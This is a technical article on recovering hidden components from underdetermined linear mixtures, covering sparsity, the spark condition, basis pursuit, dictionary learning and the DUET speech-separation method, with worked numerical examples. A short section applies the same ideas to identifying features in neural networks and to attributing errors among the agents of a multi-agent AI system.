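# Attributing a System's Aggregate Output to Its Hidden Components from Limited Observations

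## Why can the same output come from different hidden components?

Source separation is the task of recovering individual signals from recordings in which they overlap. Engineers usually illustrate it with a party where several people talk at once and each of a few microphones picks up a blend of all the voices. Kofidis (2001), in *Blind Source Separation*, lists the same problem in brain recordings, fetal heart monitoring, astronomical imaging, mobile communications and circuit testing. Engineers call the problem "blind" when they have only the blends, without the separate voices or a description of how the room mixed them. People can follow one voice in a crowd fairly easily, but Kofidis warns that the task is far harder for a computer with a few microphone recordings.

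Each speaker here is a *hidden component*, or source, which is a part of the system that contributes to the output but is not measured on its own. Each microphone is a *channel*, a measured quantity that combines the contributions of several components. Let m be the number of channels and n the number of hidden components. With three speakers and two microphones, n = 3 and m = 2. This system is *underdetermined*, meaning that n is greater than m.

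In the simplest model, every channel adds up the activities of the components, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The weights form a table with m rows and n columns, the *mixing matrix* A, and the whole model fits in one line:

x = As

Here x is the list of m readings and s is the list of n activities. Each column of A holds one component's weights across the channels, and each row holds one channel's weights across the components. The *support* of an observation is the set of components active in it, which at the party means the people talking at that moment. Real rooms break this model because walls return echoes, so a microphone picks up past sound along with present sound. But even without echoes, the same output can come from different hidden components.

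### One reading, many explanations

Take two channels and three components, with a mixing matrix whose columns are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Component 1 enters only channel 1, component 2 enters only channel 2, and component 3 enters both equally. Suppose the reading is (2,3). The activities s1, s2 and s3 then have to satisfy two equations:

s1 + s3 = 2
s2 + s3 = 3

The activity of component 3 can be any number t. The first equation then makes the activity of component 1 equal to 2 − t, and the second makes that of component 2 equal to 3 − t. Every list of the form s = (2 − t, 3 − t, t) therefore fits the reading exactly.

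| t | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | (2,3) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (2,3) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | (2,3) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | (2,3) |

Component 3 is inactive in the top row, component 1 in the third and component 2 in the last, so nobody can conclude from the reading alone that any particular component was active. Better instruments would not change this, because the readings in the example are already exact.

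The same output can come from different hidden components because some changes in activity cancel out before they reach a channel. If component 3 rises by one unit and the other two each fall by one unit, both readings stay the same. The *null space* of A is the set of all changes that leave every channel unchanged. In the example, it consists of the multiples of (−1, −1, 1). The lecture summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solving Ax = b* shows that adding each pattern in the null space to any one solution gives the complete set of solutions. The *rank* of A is the number of rows left after dropping those that the others imply, and the number of free choices is n minus the rank. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1, the single free number t. An underdetermined system always has at least n − m free choices, because the rank cannot exceed the number of channels.

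The reading still determines some facts about the hidden activities. In every row of the table, component 2 exceeds component 1 by exactly 1, so that difference is known even though neither activity is. More generally, the reading determines any weighted sum of activities that doesn't change when a null-space pattern is added. It determines a single component's activity if every null-space pattern has a zero in that component's place. If the columns had been (1,0), (0,1) and (0,1), the first channel would have given component 1's activity directly, and only the split between the other two would have remained unknown. Whether attribution is possible in an underdetermined system therefore depends on which attribution the observer wants.

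Outside knowledge can shrink the set further. If activities cannot be negative, t must lie between 0 and 2, so component 2 was active at a level of at least 1, though components 1 and 3 remain in doubt. A more powerful assumption is sparsity, which means that only a few components act at once. *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing* (Marvasti, Amini and colleagues, 2009) describes how sparsity can let an observer determine both which components are active and how strongly.

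Recording for longer does not by itself determine the activities, because each new moment adds two readings and three unknown activities. After N observations, there are 2N readings for 3N unknowns, and t can still be chosen separately at each moment. A long recording helps only if some assumption links the moments, for example that the mixing matrix stays the same and the activities follow a stable statistical pattern. Even then, it may help determine the mixing matrix but not the activities.

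### When an added channel helps

The obvious remedy is a third microphone. Suppose the new channel gives the three components weights w1, w2 and w3. Putting in the solutions found above, its reading will be

2·w1 + 3·w2 + t·(w3 − w1 − w2).

The new reading depends on t unless w3 = w1 + w2, which holds exactly when the channel's weights are a linear combination of the two existing rows, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). For instance, a channel with weights (1,1,2) is the sum of those rows, so it reads 5 whatever t is. An observer could get that 5 without the new microphone by adding the existing readings, 2 and 3. A channel with weights (1,1,1) reads 5 − t instead, so a reading of 4 means that t = 1 and the activities are (1, 2, 1).

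MIT OpenCourseWare's worked example has a redundant channel of this kind. Its matrix has three rows and four columns, but the third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2 and there are two free choices instead of the one expected from three independent equations. The third reading must equal the sum of the other two, as in (1, 5, 6). If it were 7, the equations would have no solution. A redundant channel can therefore reveal a faulty instrument or a wrong model, but it cannot separate the components.

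In practice, a nearly redundant channel is the dangerous case. With weights (1, 1, 1.99), the third reading is 5 − 0.01t, which in principle determines t. But an error of 0.01 in that reading shifts the estimate of t by a full unit, enough to move from one row of the table to the next. Two microphones side by side have roughly this problem.

Noise can also make a system underdetermined, even when it has as many channels as components. Kofidis points out that a disturbance in a channel can count as an additional hidden component that enters only that channel, with weight 1. Without noise, three components can be recovered from three independent channels. If each channel has its own noise, there are six hidden components behind three readings, and perfect recovery is impossible unless the noise is weak enough to ignore.

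### Mixing, activity and cause

People who ask "which component was responsible?" may want to know how each component contributes to the channels (mixing), how active each one was on a given occasion (activity), or whether one of them caused some outcome (cause). They can easily switch between these questions without noticing.

In the three-component example, the mixing matrix A was known exactly, but the activities still could not be determined. If there are at least as many channels as components, and no column of A is a combination of the others, anyone who knows A can invert it and calculate the activities. With fewer channels than components, Kofidis writes, identifying the mixing and extracting the sources become "two different problems". Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, also note that the mixing may be recoverable in this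 case even when the sources are not. Recovering the activities requires assumptions beyond those used to estimate A. Engineers therefore often estimate A first and the activities afterwards, as *Underdetermined Blind Identification via k-Sparse Component Analysis* (2020) explains.

In an example from Eriksson and Koivunen's *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, unlimited data would determine the mixing matrix but not which pair of components was noisy. The example has four independent components and two channels, and the matrix has columns (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). There are two independent Gaussian disturbances, g1 and g2. In one version, component 3 carries g1 and component 4 carries g2. In the other, components 3 and 4 carry no disturbance, while component 1 carries g1 + g2 and component 2 carries g1 − g2. Both versions produce identical output in the two channels at every moment.

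Knowing how active each component is isn't enough to determine which ones caused an outcome. In the earlier example, the third microphone made it possible to determine that the activities were (1, 2, 1). Components 1 and 3 each supply one unit of channel 1's reading of 2. If an alarm connected to that channel sounds above 1.5, silencing either component would have prevented it. If it sounds above 0.5, silencing either one alone would have changed nothing, because the other was enough. The activities are the same in both cases, but only in the second would the alarm have sounded without component 3. Component 2 is the most active, but it is irrelevant to the alarm because it does not contribute to channel 1.

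That calculation also assumes that the remaining components behave as before. But when one guest at a party stops talking, another may start, or the whole table may fall quiet. A list of activities doesn't show these reactions. To establish a cause, an observer needs to know how the outcome depends on the channels and how the components respond to one another. The direct way to learn both is to intervene. Wang and Seigal note that mixing matrices can reveal causal relations between the *measured* variables, but these relations describe the system's general structure and don't show what produced a particular event.

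### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is *identifiable* if the observations fix it uniquely under stated assumptions, apart from the order and scale of the components. *Identifiability for Blind Source Separation of Multiple Finite Alphabet Linear Mixtures* (2015) treats this as the minimal requirement behind any valid recovery method. Identifiability depends on the problem and its assumptions, so a working algorithm is not evidence that the problem meets the requirement. For example, one textbook method finds a solution by setting the free variables to zero. For the reading (2,3), it returns (2, 3, 0), which makes component 3 look inactive. If the columns of the same matrix are reordered with (1,1) first and (0,1) last, the method makes component 2 look inactive instead, so neither answer is evidence of which components were active.

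Papers differ on what must be unique for a model to be called identifiable. Wang and Seigal require only the mixing matrix to be unique. Eriksson and Koivunen do too, and they call a model "separable" if a linear operation on the channels recovers the sources themselves. They show that a separable model needs at least as many channels as sources. A claim of identifiability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the mixing matrix or the sources are unique.

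Mixing can be ambiguous as well, and the running example is a case of it. Suppose an observer knows only that the components are independent and that exactly one of them is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal show that this is not enough to recover the matrix with columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Replace its last column by (1,2), redistribute the random parts among the components, and both matrices produce the same readings:

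- with last column (1,1), the activities are e1, e2 − g1 + g2, and g1 + g2;
- with last column (1,2), the activities are e1 + g1, e2, and g2.

Different sets of hidden components can produce exactly the same output. Suppose one component affects only channel 1, a second affects only channel 2, and a third affects both. Let e1 and e2 be non-Gaussian and g1 and g2 be Gaussian with equal variance, with all four independent. In one account, the three components are e1, e2 + g2 − g1, and g1 + g2, and the third affects both channels equally. In the other, they are e1 + g1, e2, and g2, and the third affects channel 2 twice as strongly as channel 1. Both accounts give e1 + g1 + g2 in channel 1 and e2 + 2·g2 in channel 2, so no amount of data from these channels could decide between them.

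When the observer has to learn the mixing from the data, the order and scale of the components remain undetermined even in the best case. Doubling component 3's column from (1,1) to (2,2) and halving its activity leaves every reading the same, as does swapping two columns along with their activities. The scaling factor can also be negative, so the sign of a component is arbitrary too. Researchers commonly fix the scale by convention, for example by giving every source unit variance, but this leaves order and sign undecided. The observer can still say that component 3 was twice as active today as yesterday, because the scaling factor cancels, but can't say that it was more active than component 1 unless something outside the data fixes their units. Names also have to come from outside the data: the analysis may isolate a voice, but somebody who knows the guests has to recognise whose it is.

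### From microphones to AI systems

An artificial neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called *activations*, at each of its layers. In the model x = As, each number is a channel, and the hidden components are *features*, the properties of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Each feature's column in A is its direction in the space of activations. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which makes the problem underdetermined. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for this problem, relies on few features being active at a time.

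Researchers can read every channel in the network exactly, but nobody has a list of the features, and there may be no further source of measurements to add. Recording the next layer as well adds no new information if the network computes that layer entirely from activations already recorded, though it may put the same information in a more convenient form.

The other application is to systems in which several AI agents or software modules share a task. For example, one agent searches for documents, another extracts figures, and a third writes the answer the user receives. The agents are the hidden components and the answer is the channel. The linear model is only an analogy here, because an agent that rewrites or discards another agent's draft is not adding to it with a fixed weight. The same ambiguity still arises. A wrong figure could have come from a bad document, a faulty extraction or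 a writing error, and the answer may look the same in all of these cases. A *trace*, the recorded sequence of each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, supplies extra channels, but the condition on extra channels still applies, so a log that only repeats the final answer doesn't rule out any of these explanations. People who investigate such a failure also tend to want its cause, and even a complete record of what every agent did does not by itself identify that.

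## When does sparsity show which components were active?

When several people talk at once all evening at a party, sparsity may be a poor assumption for the recording as a whole. Engineers therefore split it into short moments and narrow bands of pitch, because only a few voices carry much energy in any one piece. *Probability Estimation for Recoverability Analysis of Blind Source Separation* (Li, Amari and colleagues, 2006) suggests such a transformation for speech and images, which are often not sparse as recorded.

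A list of activities is *k-sparse* if at most k of its entries are nonzero. An observer who knows the mixing matrix A exactly can use sparsity to identify which components were active, provided that no two different k-sparse lists produce the same reading.

### The spark condition

The *spark* of A is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In the earlier example with columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), no column is a multiple of another, but the third is the sum of the first two, so the spark is 3. Lu (2026) proves in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* that every reading has at most one k-sparse explanation exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

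If two different k-sparse lists give the same reading, their difference changes no channel and has at most 2k nonzero entries. Some set of at most 2k columns is therefore dependent, so the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, some nonzero null-space pattern has at most 2k nonzero entries. Splitting those entries into two groups of at most k and reversing the signs in the second group gives two different k-sparse lists with the same reading.

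The spark can't exceed m + 1, because any m + 1 columns with m entries each are dependent. A matrix with random, continuously distributed weights reaches this maximum with probability one when n is greater than m, so k can be as large as m/2. The theorem can also be used to check a single explanation, however the observer found it. If the number of active components is less than half the spark, the explanation is the sparsest one, although the system itself may not have been sparse on that occasion.

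With a spark of 3, the example only guarantees uniqueness for one active component. The reading (2,3) is not a multiple of any column, so no single component explains it, but each of the three pairs does:

| Active pair | Activities | Sum of absolute values | Same sum if column 3 is rescaled to (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2, 3, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | (−1, 0, 3) | 4 | 8.5 |

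If activities can't be negative, the last row is ruled out. The other two rows have the same number of active components, so counting them can't break the tie. A common way to break it is to choose the list with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). That list is (0, 1, 2), so this method gives the wrong answer if components 1 and 2 were the active ones.

The choice also depends on the units. If component 3 is measured in smaller units, so that its column becomes (0.4, 0.4), its activity is multiplied by 2.5, and (2, 3, 0) then has the smallest sum. Since the scale of a component is often arbitrary, engineers commonly give all columns unit length before comparing sums. Here that restores (0, 1, 2), with a sum of about 3.8, but adopting this convention provides no evidence about who was talking.

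### Every activity or almost every activity

The spark condition is strict because it rules out all ambiguity. Take three channels and five components, with columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,1) and (1,2,3). Any three of these are independent, so the spark is 4 and the guarantee again covers only one active component. With k = 2, the reading (1,1,0) is ambiguous. Components 1 and 2 could each have an activity of 1, or component 4 could have an activity of 1 and component 3 an activity of −1.

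But readings like this are rare. The readings that each of the ten pairs of components can produce form a plane in the three-dimensional space of all readings. A reading has two explanations only if it lies on a line where the planes of two pairs with no common member cross. There are 15 such lines, because there are five ways to leave out one component and three ways to split the other four into pairs. Each plane contains three of these lines, and every other reading on the plane has just one explanation with at most two active components.

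Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, prove more generally that if the spark is m + 1, almost every k-sparse activity is the only k-sparse explanation of its reading for k up to m − 1, instead of m/2. The exceptions have zero volume among the activities with a given support. To see why, suppose that one set of k components could reproduce the reading of every activity of another set. Each column of the second set would then be a combination of the k columns in the first. But those k columns and one found only in the second set make at most m columns, so they are independent. The activities whose readings the first set can reproduce therefore fill at most a lower-dimensional slice of the second set's activities.

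The limit of m − 1 active components cannot be raised. With two channels and two active components, every pair can produce any reading, which is why (2,3) had three explanations. For the same reason, finding a pair that fits (2,3) is no evidence that only two components were active. With three channels, a reading chosen at random would almost never lie exactly on one of the ten planes, so an exact fit by two components does support the assumption of sparsity.

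How reassuring "almost every" is depends on the system. If components 1 and 2 always switch on together at equal strength, their readings always fall on an ambiguous line. Noise also widens these lines into strips. Suppose components 1 and 2 have activities of 1 and 1.1, so the noiseless reading is (1, 1.1, 0), and each channel can be off by 0.05. The observer may then read (1.05, 1.05, 0) and wrongly attribute it to components 3 and 4, which fit it exactly with activities of −1.05 and 1.05.

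### Basis pursuit

Uniqueness doesn't tell anyone how to find the explanation. Trying all supports is easy with five components and k = 2, but 1,000 components with k = 10 have about 2.6 × 10²³ supports, and Lai and colleagues note that the general search problem is NP-hard. *Basis pursuit* avoids the search by minimising the sum of absolute values over all lists that fit the reading, and it works as follows:

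1. Write each activity as the difference of two non-negative numbers, so that 3 becomes 3 − 0 and −1 becomes 0 − 1.
2. Minimise the total of all these numbers, subject to As = x. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.
3. Take the components with nonzero activity as the support.

In the running example, basis pursuit minimises |2 − t| + |3 − t| + |t|. The graph of this sum has straight pieces that meet at t = 0, 2 and 3, the three pairs in the table, and its lowest point is at t = 2. Li and colleagues point out that the solution of a linear programme of this kind has at most m nonzero entries. So if the truth is (1, 2, 1), with all three components active, basis pursuit can't return it.

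Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse activity exactly when the null space has the *null space property*: in every nonzero null-space pattern, the absolute values of any k entries add up to less than those of the remaining entries. The pattern in the example is (−1, −1, 1). Any single entry has absolute value 1, and the absolute values of the other two add up to 2, so basis pursuit works for one active component. It fails for some pairs of active components, because the absolute values of any two entries add up to 2, which is more than the 1 that remains.

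Lai and colleagues also give a test for an individual activity. For each null-space pattern, the total is the sum of its entries on the active components, with the sign reversed wherever the component's activity is negative. Basis pursuit succeeds if, for every pattern, the absolute value of this total is smaller than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. For (2, 3, 0), the total is −2 and the other entry has absolute value 1, so the test fails. For (0, 1, 2), the total is 0, so the test passes.

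Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends only on the support and signs of the activities, so it gets the pair 1 and 2 wrong whenever both activities are positive, not just when their sizes are 2 and 3. On the 15 ambiguous lines, by contrast, a small change in activity removes the problem. Lai and colleagues prove that for real-valued matrices with k between m/2 and m, there is some combination of support and signs for which basis pursuit always fails. In this range, almost every activity may have a unique sparse explanation, but basis pursuit won't reliably find it.

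### Coherence and orthogonal matching pursuit

Checking the spark or the null space property directly means going through a huge number of column sets. *Mutual coherence*, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns after scaling all columns to unit length, so it is 0 for perpendicular columns and 1 for parallel ones. Lu shows that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, which guarantees a unique k-sparse explanation whenever

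k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For columns of unit length, he also shows that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse activity if μ is below 1/(3k). In the two-channel example μ is about 0.71, so the first bound covers k = 1, which is the right answer. In the five-component example μ is about 0.93, so the coherence bound shows only that the spark is at least 3, although it is 4.

Coherence gives a very pessimistic guarantee in larger systems. When n is much larger than m, coherence can't fall below about 1/√m, the Welch bound. With 400 channels and far more components, it can therefore guarantee uniqueness for at most about 10 active components, while the spark may allow 200. Coherence depends only on the most strongly correlated pair of columns, so a single highly correlated pair can ruin the guarantee for all components.

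Coherence is well suited to explaining *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which builds the support one component at a time. With columns of unit length, the procedure is:

1. Start with an empty support and treat the whole reading as unexplained.
2. Add the component whose column has the largest absolute inner product with the unexplained part.
3. Refit the activities of all chosen components by least squares, and subtract the fit from the reading.
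4. Repeat from step 2 until k components are in the support or the unexplained part is as small as the noise.

The refit leaves a remainder perpendicular to every chosen column, so the procedure never picks the same component twice.

For the reading (2, 3), the inner products are 2, 3 and about 3.5, so the procedure picks component 3 first. The best fit with component 3 alone is (2.5, 2.5), which leaves a residual of (−0.5, 0.5). Components 1 and 2 now tie. Depending on the tie-break, the procedure ends at (−1, 0, 3) or (0, 1, 2). It can't reach (2, 3, 0) because it never removes a component it has picked.

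The same bound on k guarantees that the procedure succeeds when there is no noise. Let the largest true activity have absolute value M. The inner product of its column with the reading is at least M − (k − 1)μM in absolute value, since each of the other active components can cancel at most μM. For an inactive component's column, the inner product is at most kμM in absolute value. If k < ½(1 + 1/μ), the first bound exceeds the second, so the procedure picks an active component. What remains is still a combination of the active columns, so the same argument applies at each step until nothing is left.

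### How many channels are enough?

The *restricted isometry property* takes in more than pairs of columns. A matrix has this property at order k, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if every k-sparse list s satisfies

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²,

where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Mixing then roughly preserves the size of sparse activities. At order 2k, the property also keeps different k-sparse lists apart, since the difference between two of them is 2k-sparse and can't disappear in the channels. If δ is small enough at order 2k, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse activity.

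Random matrices satisfy such conditions with surprisingly few channels. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the usual requirement from compressed sensing, the field that studies recovery from few measurements:

m ≥ C k log(n/k),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m, n or k. With 10,000 components and 20 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 124, and doubling the number of components adds only about 14. Marvasti and colleagues separate this from the algebraic minimum of 2k, which would be 40 channels here. Forty may be enough for uniqueness with perfect readings, but stable recovery needs a number of channels of the order of k log(n/k). A guarantee based on coherence would need the order of k² log n, which is about 3,700 before constants. Much of the practical appeal of compressed sensing comes from the gap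 between these last two figures.

These results apply to randomly drawn matrices. An engineer designing a scanner can often give it a similar matrix, but a room's acoustics and a trained network's feature directions are not drawn at random. Verifying restricted isometry is easy for a small matrix, but the number of column sets to check grows so quickly with n and k that verification soon becomes impractical.

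### The transition between success and failure

For large random matrices, basis pursuit switches from almost certain success to almost certain failure over a narrow range in the number of active components. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) describes the boundary with two ratios, channels to components (m/n) and active components to channels (k/m). As the system grows, the success rate approaches 1 when k/m is below a critical value, which depends on m/n, and 0 when it is above. With half as many channels as components, the critical value is about 0.385, so 100 channels can handle roughly 38 active components out of 200. The critical value is higher if activities can't be negative and the solver enforces this.

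In the two-channel example, the lists of three activities whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form an octahedron with 6 corners and 12 edges. Each corner stands for one active component with a given sign, and each edge for a pair with given signs. Multiplying by A flattens the octahedron into a hexagon. All 6 corners remain corners, so basis pursuit always recovers a single active component, but only 6 of the 12 edges stay on the boundary. The edge for components 1 and 2 with both activities positive, for example, now runs through the interior. If all pairs and signs are equally likely, basis pursuit therefore recovers half of the two-component activities. Donoho and Tanner also use the fraction of faces that stay on the boundary, but in higher dimensions, where it drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

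*Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains why the change is sudden. Some directions away from the true activity don't increase the sum of absolute values. Basis pursuit succeeds exactly when no nonzero direction of this kind lies in the null space of A. In the example, moving from (2, 3, 0) along (−1, −1, 1) lowers the sum, so basis pursuit returns a wrong answer. The directions that don't increase the sum form a cone, and the paper defines the cone's "statistical dimension", which extends ordinary dimension from flat spaces to cones. For a Gaussian random matrix, basis pursuit goes from usually failing to usually succeeding as the number of channels passes this dimension, and the transition spans about √n channels.

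Donoho and Tanner tested whether the boundary holds only for Gaussian matrices. They solved 2,948,000 problems with several other kinds of random matrix, including ones with entries of only 0 and 1, and checked whether each solution matched the true activity to six digits. The points of 50% success lay very close to the Gaussian prediction. Statistical tests rejected exact agreement at finite sizes, but the differences shrank as the systems grew. This is strong evidence that the boundary holds for a broad class of random matrices. It doesn't hold for all matrices, and Donoho and Tanner mention the matrix of all ones as a trivial exception. Their experiments also chose the active components at random, whereas a system whose components tend to act in particular groups may repeatedly activate a set for which recovery fails.

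The Donoho–Tanner boundary limits basis pursuit, but the data can contain enough information to recover activities beyond it. Lai and colleagues ran 1,000 trials at each sparsity level using random matrices with 64 channels and 128 components, for which the boundary is at about 25 active components. Basis pursuit failed well before 32 active components, which is m/2. They also tried a method that finds the k largest activities in the current solution, minimises the sum of the absolute values of the others, and repeats. This method often recovered activities with more than 32 active components, but they did not prove that it converges, and it requires a value for k.

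### What noise does to the answer

Noise affects the support and the magnitudes differently. In the five-component example, if components 1 and 2 have activities of 1 and 1.1 and only the third channel has an error, of 0.01, the reading is (1, 1.1, 0.01). No pair of components fits this reading exactly any more, but all ten sets of three do, so requiring an exact fit with the fewest components now gives ten answers instead of one.

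Basis pursuit, with columns of unit length, gives 0.99 for component 1, 1.09 for component 2 and 0.01 for component 4. The magnitudes have barely changed, but the support now includes component 4, which was inactive. *Analysis of Sparse Representation and Blind Source Separation* (Li, Cichocki and Amari, 2004) likewise concludes that the ℓ1 solution is robust to noise and the sparsest solution is not. The example suggests that this robustness applies to the magnitudes, since even a tiny disturbance can change which components have nonzero estimated activity.

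In practice, solvers allow a mismatch of up to the expected noise. Suppose the error across all channels has a length of at most ε, and A has the restricted isometry property at order 2k with constant δ below 1. If a k-sparse list fits the reading to within ε, its distance from the true activity is at most

2ε / √(1 − δ).

This follows because the two lists produce channel values at most 2ε apart, and their difference is 2k-sparse. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.28. A component estimated above this limit, for example at 1, was therefore certainly active, while one estimated below it, for example at 0.2, may have been silent. A component whose true activity was below the limit may also be missing from the list.

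The bound guarantees nothing when δ reaches 1, as it does for the five components with k = 2. Any four of their columns are linearly dependent, so an observer given the reading (1.05, 1.05, 0) could infer an entirely different pair of active components. Nearly parallel columns cause a milder form of this problem. If two components have columns (1, 0) and (1, 0.02), the reading (1, 0.01) fits either of them at an activity of 1, with an error of 0.01 in the second channel. The observer gets the magnitude right in either case but can't tell which component was active.

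Conversely, a solver can find the correct support but the wrong magnitudes. Many solvers minimise the misfit plus a penalty on the sum of absolute values, instead of fixing a noise limit. With one channel and one component, such a solver might minimise ½(x − s)² + 0.3|s|, where x is the reading and s is the activity. A reading of 2 then gives an activity of 1.7, and a reading of 0.2 gives 0. The penalty removes small false activities, but it also shrinks real ones and removes weak ones. Refitting the remaining components by least squares, without the penalty, brings the 1.7 back to 2, but it can't recover a component that the penalty removed.

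## Can we also learn how the components are mixed?

Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both assume that the mixing matrix A is known. At a real party it is unknown, because the weights depend on where each guest stands. *Dictionary learning*, which signal engineers also call *sparse component analysis*, estimates both the matrix and the activities from the readings alone. This can work because when activity is sparse, the readings lie on a limited set of lines or planes, from which we can recover the columns of A.

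### Lines, planes and crossings

If only one component acts at a time in the two-channel example with columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), each component's readings lie on a line through the origin in the direction of its column. For example, component 3 produces the reading (2,2) when its activity is 2 and (−1,−1) when its activity is −1. A plot of many readings therefore shows three lines, which give the directions of A's three columns.

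If two components act at once, their readings in two channels spread over the whole plot and the lines disappear. With a third channel, the readings of any two components stay on a plane through the origin. In general, when k components are active, the reading lies in a k-dimensional *subspace*, the set of all combinations of their k columns. Column 1 lies in the plane of every pair that includes component 1, so an observer who knows these planes can find column 1 along the line where they cross.

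Some crossings are not columns, though. In the earlier five-component example, the ten planes cross along the five columns and also along the 15 ambiguous lines. Each column lies on four planes, while each ambiguous line lies on only two, so the observer can tell them apart by counting planes.

### One voice at a time

The Degenerate Unmixing Estimation Technique (DUET) uses the one-at-a-time case to separate speech recorded by two microphones. It assumes that the sound at each moment in each narrow band of pitch comes from a single speaker. The audio-separation library nussl includes a version of it, which works roughly as follows:

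1. Split both recordings into pieces by time and frequency.
2. In each piece, compare the two channels to get a loudness ratio and a delay.
3. Count how often each combination of ratio and delay occurs. A speaker's position determines both numbers, so each speaker produces a peak in the counts.
4. Assign each piece to the speaker with the nearest peak, and rebuild each voice from its own pieces.

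The ratio and the delay together serve as the speaker's column of A. The delay makes that column depend on frequency, which the simple model x = As does not allow.

In *Phase Aliasing Correction For Robust Blind Source Separation Using DUET*, Wang, Yılmaz and Zhou (2011) say that DUET can separate three or more voices from two recordings, at least in some cases. They also describe a weakness in how it measures delay. DUET relies on phase, the position within a sound wave's cycle, which repeats every cycle. If the microphones are 10 cm apart, sound from the side reaches one about 0.3 milliseconds after the other. Above roughly 1,700 Hz, that delay is more than half a cycle, and DUET can't tell a late wave from an early one.

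The assumption of a single speaker per piece can fail too. He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Harvesting Partially-Disjoint Time-Frequency Information for Improving Degenerate Unmixing Estimation Technique*, point out that when voices overlap in both time and frequency, DUET leaves interference in the separated voices. DUET assigns the whole piece to one speaker, including the part that came from another speaker.

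### Finding the planes

If several components act at once, the observer has to sort the readings by subspace, a task called *subspace clustering*. Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, do this by voting. With three channels, two angles describe any plane through the origin. Each reading votes for all the planes that contain it, which form a curve on a chart of the two angles. The curves of readings from the same plane meet at one point, so the points with the most votes identify the planes. The algorithm then intersects the planes to find the columns.

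They tested this on four sources mixed into three channels, with two sources active in each of 1,000 samples. The chart showed the expected six peaks, and the recovered sources had signal-to-noise ratios of 36 to 38 decibels. With 1% noise in the channels, a coarser chart still gave an average of 20 decibels. When they replaced 80% of the samples with random outliers, the error in the estimated matrix was as low as before, because votes from outliers are scattered across the chart and don't hide the peaks formed by samples from the same plane.

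The method becomes impractical as channels are added. Three channels and 360 steps per angle need a chart with about 130,000 cells. Ten channels need nine angles, and at the same resolution the chart would have about 10²³ cells.

### What the conditions prevent

In *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures*, Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki (2005) aim to identify both A and the activities from their product alone. Theis and colleagues state the conditions for identifying A: any m of its columns are independent, at most m − 1 components act at once, and every combination of m − 1 components occurs often enough.

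Independence prevents different groups of components from sharing a subspace. If there are three channels and columns 1, 2 and 3 lie in one plane, any two of these components produce readings in that plane. We can't determine the directions of the three columns from those readings alone.

The readings lie on planes because the number of components active at once is limited. If m components were active at once, the readings would fill the whole space.

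Without the condition on combinations, a component that always acts with the same partners could not be separated from them. Suppose there are four components and three channels, but only two pairs ever act: 1 with 2, and 3 with 4. The observer finds two planes, which cross along a line that matches none of the four columns. Any two different directions in a plane reproduce its readings equally well, so the readings don't determine the columns. If component 1 also acts with component 3, a second plane contains column 1, and the line where it crosses the first gives that column's direction. In a neural network with thousands of features, most combinations will never appear in the data.

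It is also easy to underestimate how many readings "often enough" requires. When there are at least as many channels as components, researchers often rely on a result from Georgiev and colleagues that requires n readings on each subspace spanned by n − 1 columns, with any n − 1 of these readings independent. Cohen and Gillis (2018) show in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this isn't always enough.

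Their counterexample has three components, two of them active in each reading. In a flat cross-section, the three planes become the sides of a triangle and the columns become its corners. The counterexample adds a second triangle whose sides, extended if necessary, cross those of the first at nine points, and places one reading at each point. Every side of both triangles then contains three readings. Both triangles fit all the data, so the observer can't tell which triangle's corners are the true columns.

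Randomly placed readings would almost never line up like this. Nine readings are also enough if the three sides contain four, three and two of them, with none at a corner. The sides of any triangle that fits must cover the group of four, so one side passes through at least two of those readings and is therefore the line containing all four. The other two sides must cover the group of three, so by the same argument one of them is the line containing all three. The last two readings determine the third side.

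### When a good fit is enough

An observer who doesn't know the true matrix A can still check whether a learned matrix reproduces every reading with at most k active components. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the readings are sufficiently varied and the spark of A is greater than 2k, any matrix B with n columns that passes this check has the same columns as A, apart from order and scale. The theorem doesn't assume that B meets the spark condition. The limit on B's number of columns is essential, because a matrix with one column for every reading could reproduce any set of readings.

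The case k = 1 needs only n readings. Record each component once, alone and with an activity of 1, so that reading i is simply aᵢ, the i-th column of A. Suppose B also reproduces these readings with one active component each. Then every aᵢ equals some number cᵢ times a column of B, and the proof has three steps:

1. The number cᵢ isn't zero, because a spark greater than 2 means that A has no column of zeros.
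2. Two different readings can't come from the same column of B. Their columns in A would then be parallel, which a spark greater than 2 also rules out.
3. The n readings therefore come from n different columns of B. Since B has only n columns, each of them is a rescaled column of A.

Once the matrix is known, the spark condition also fixes the activities.

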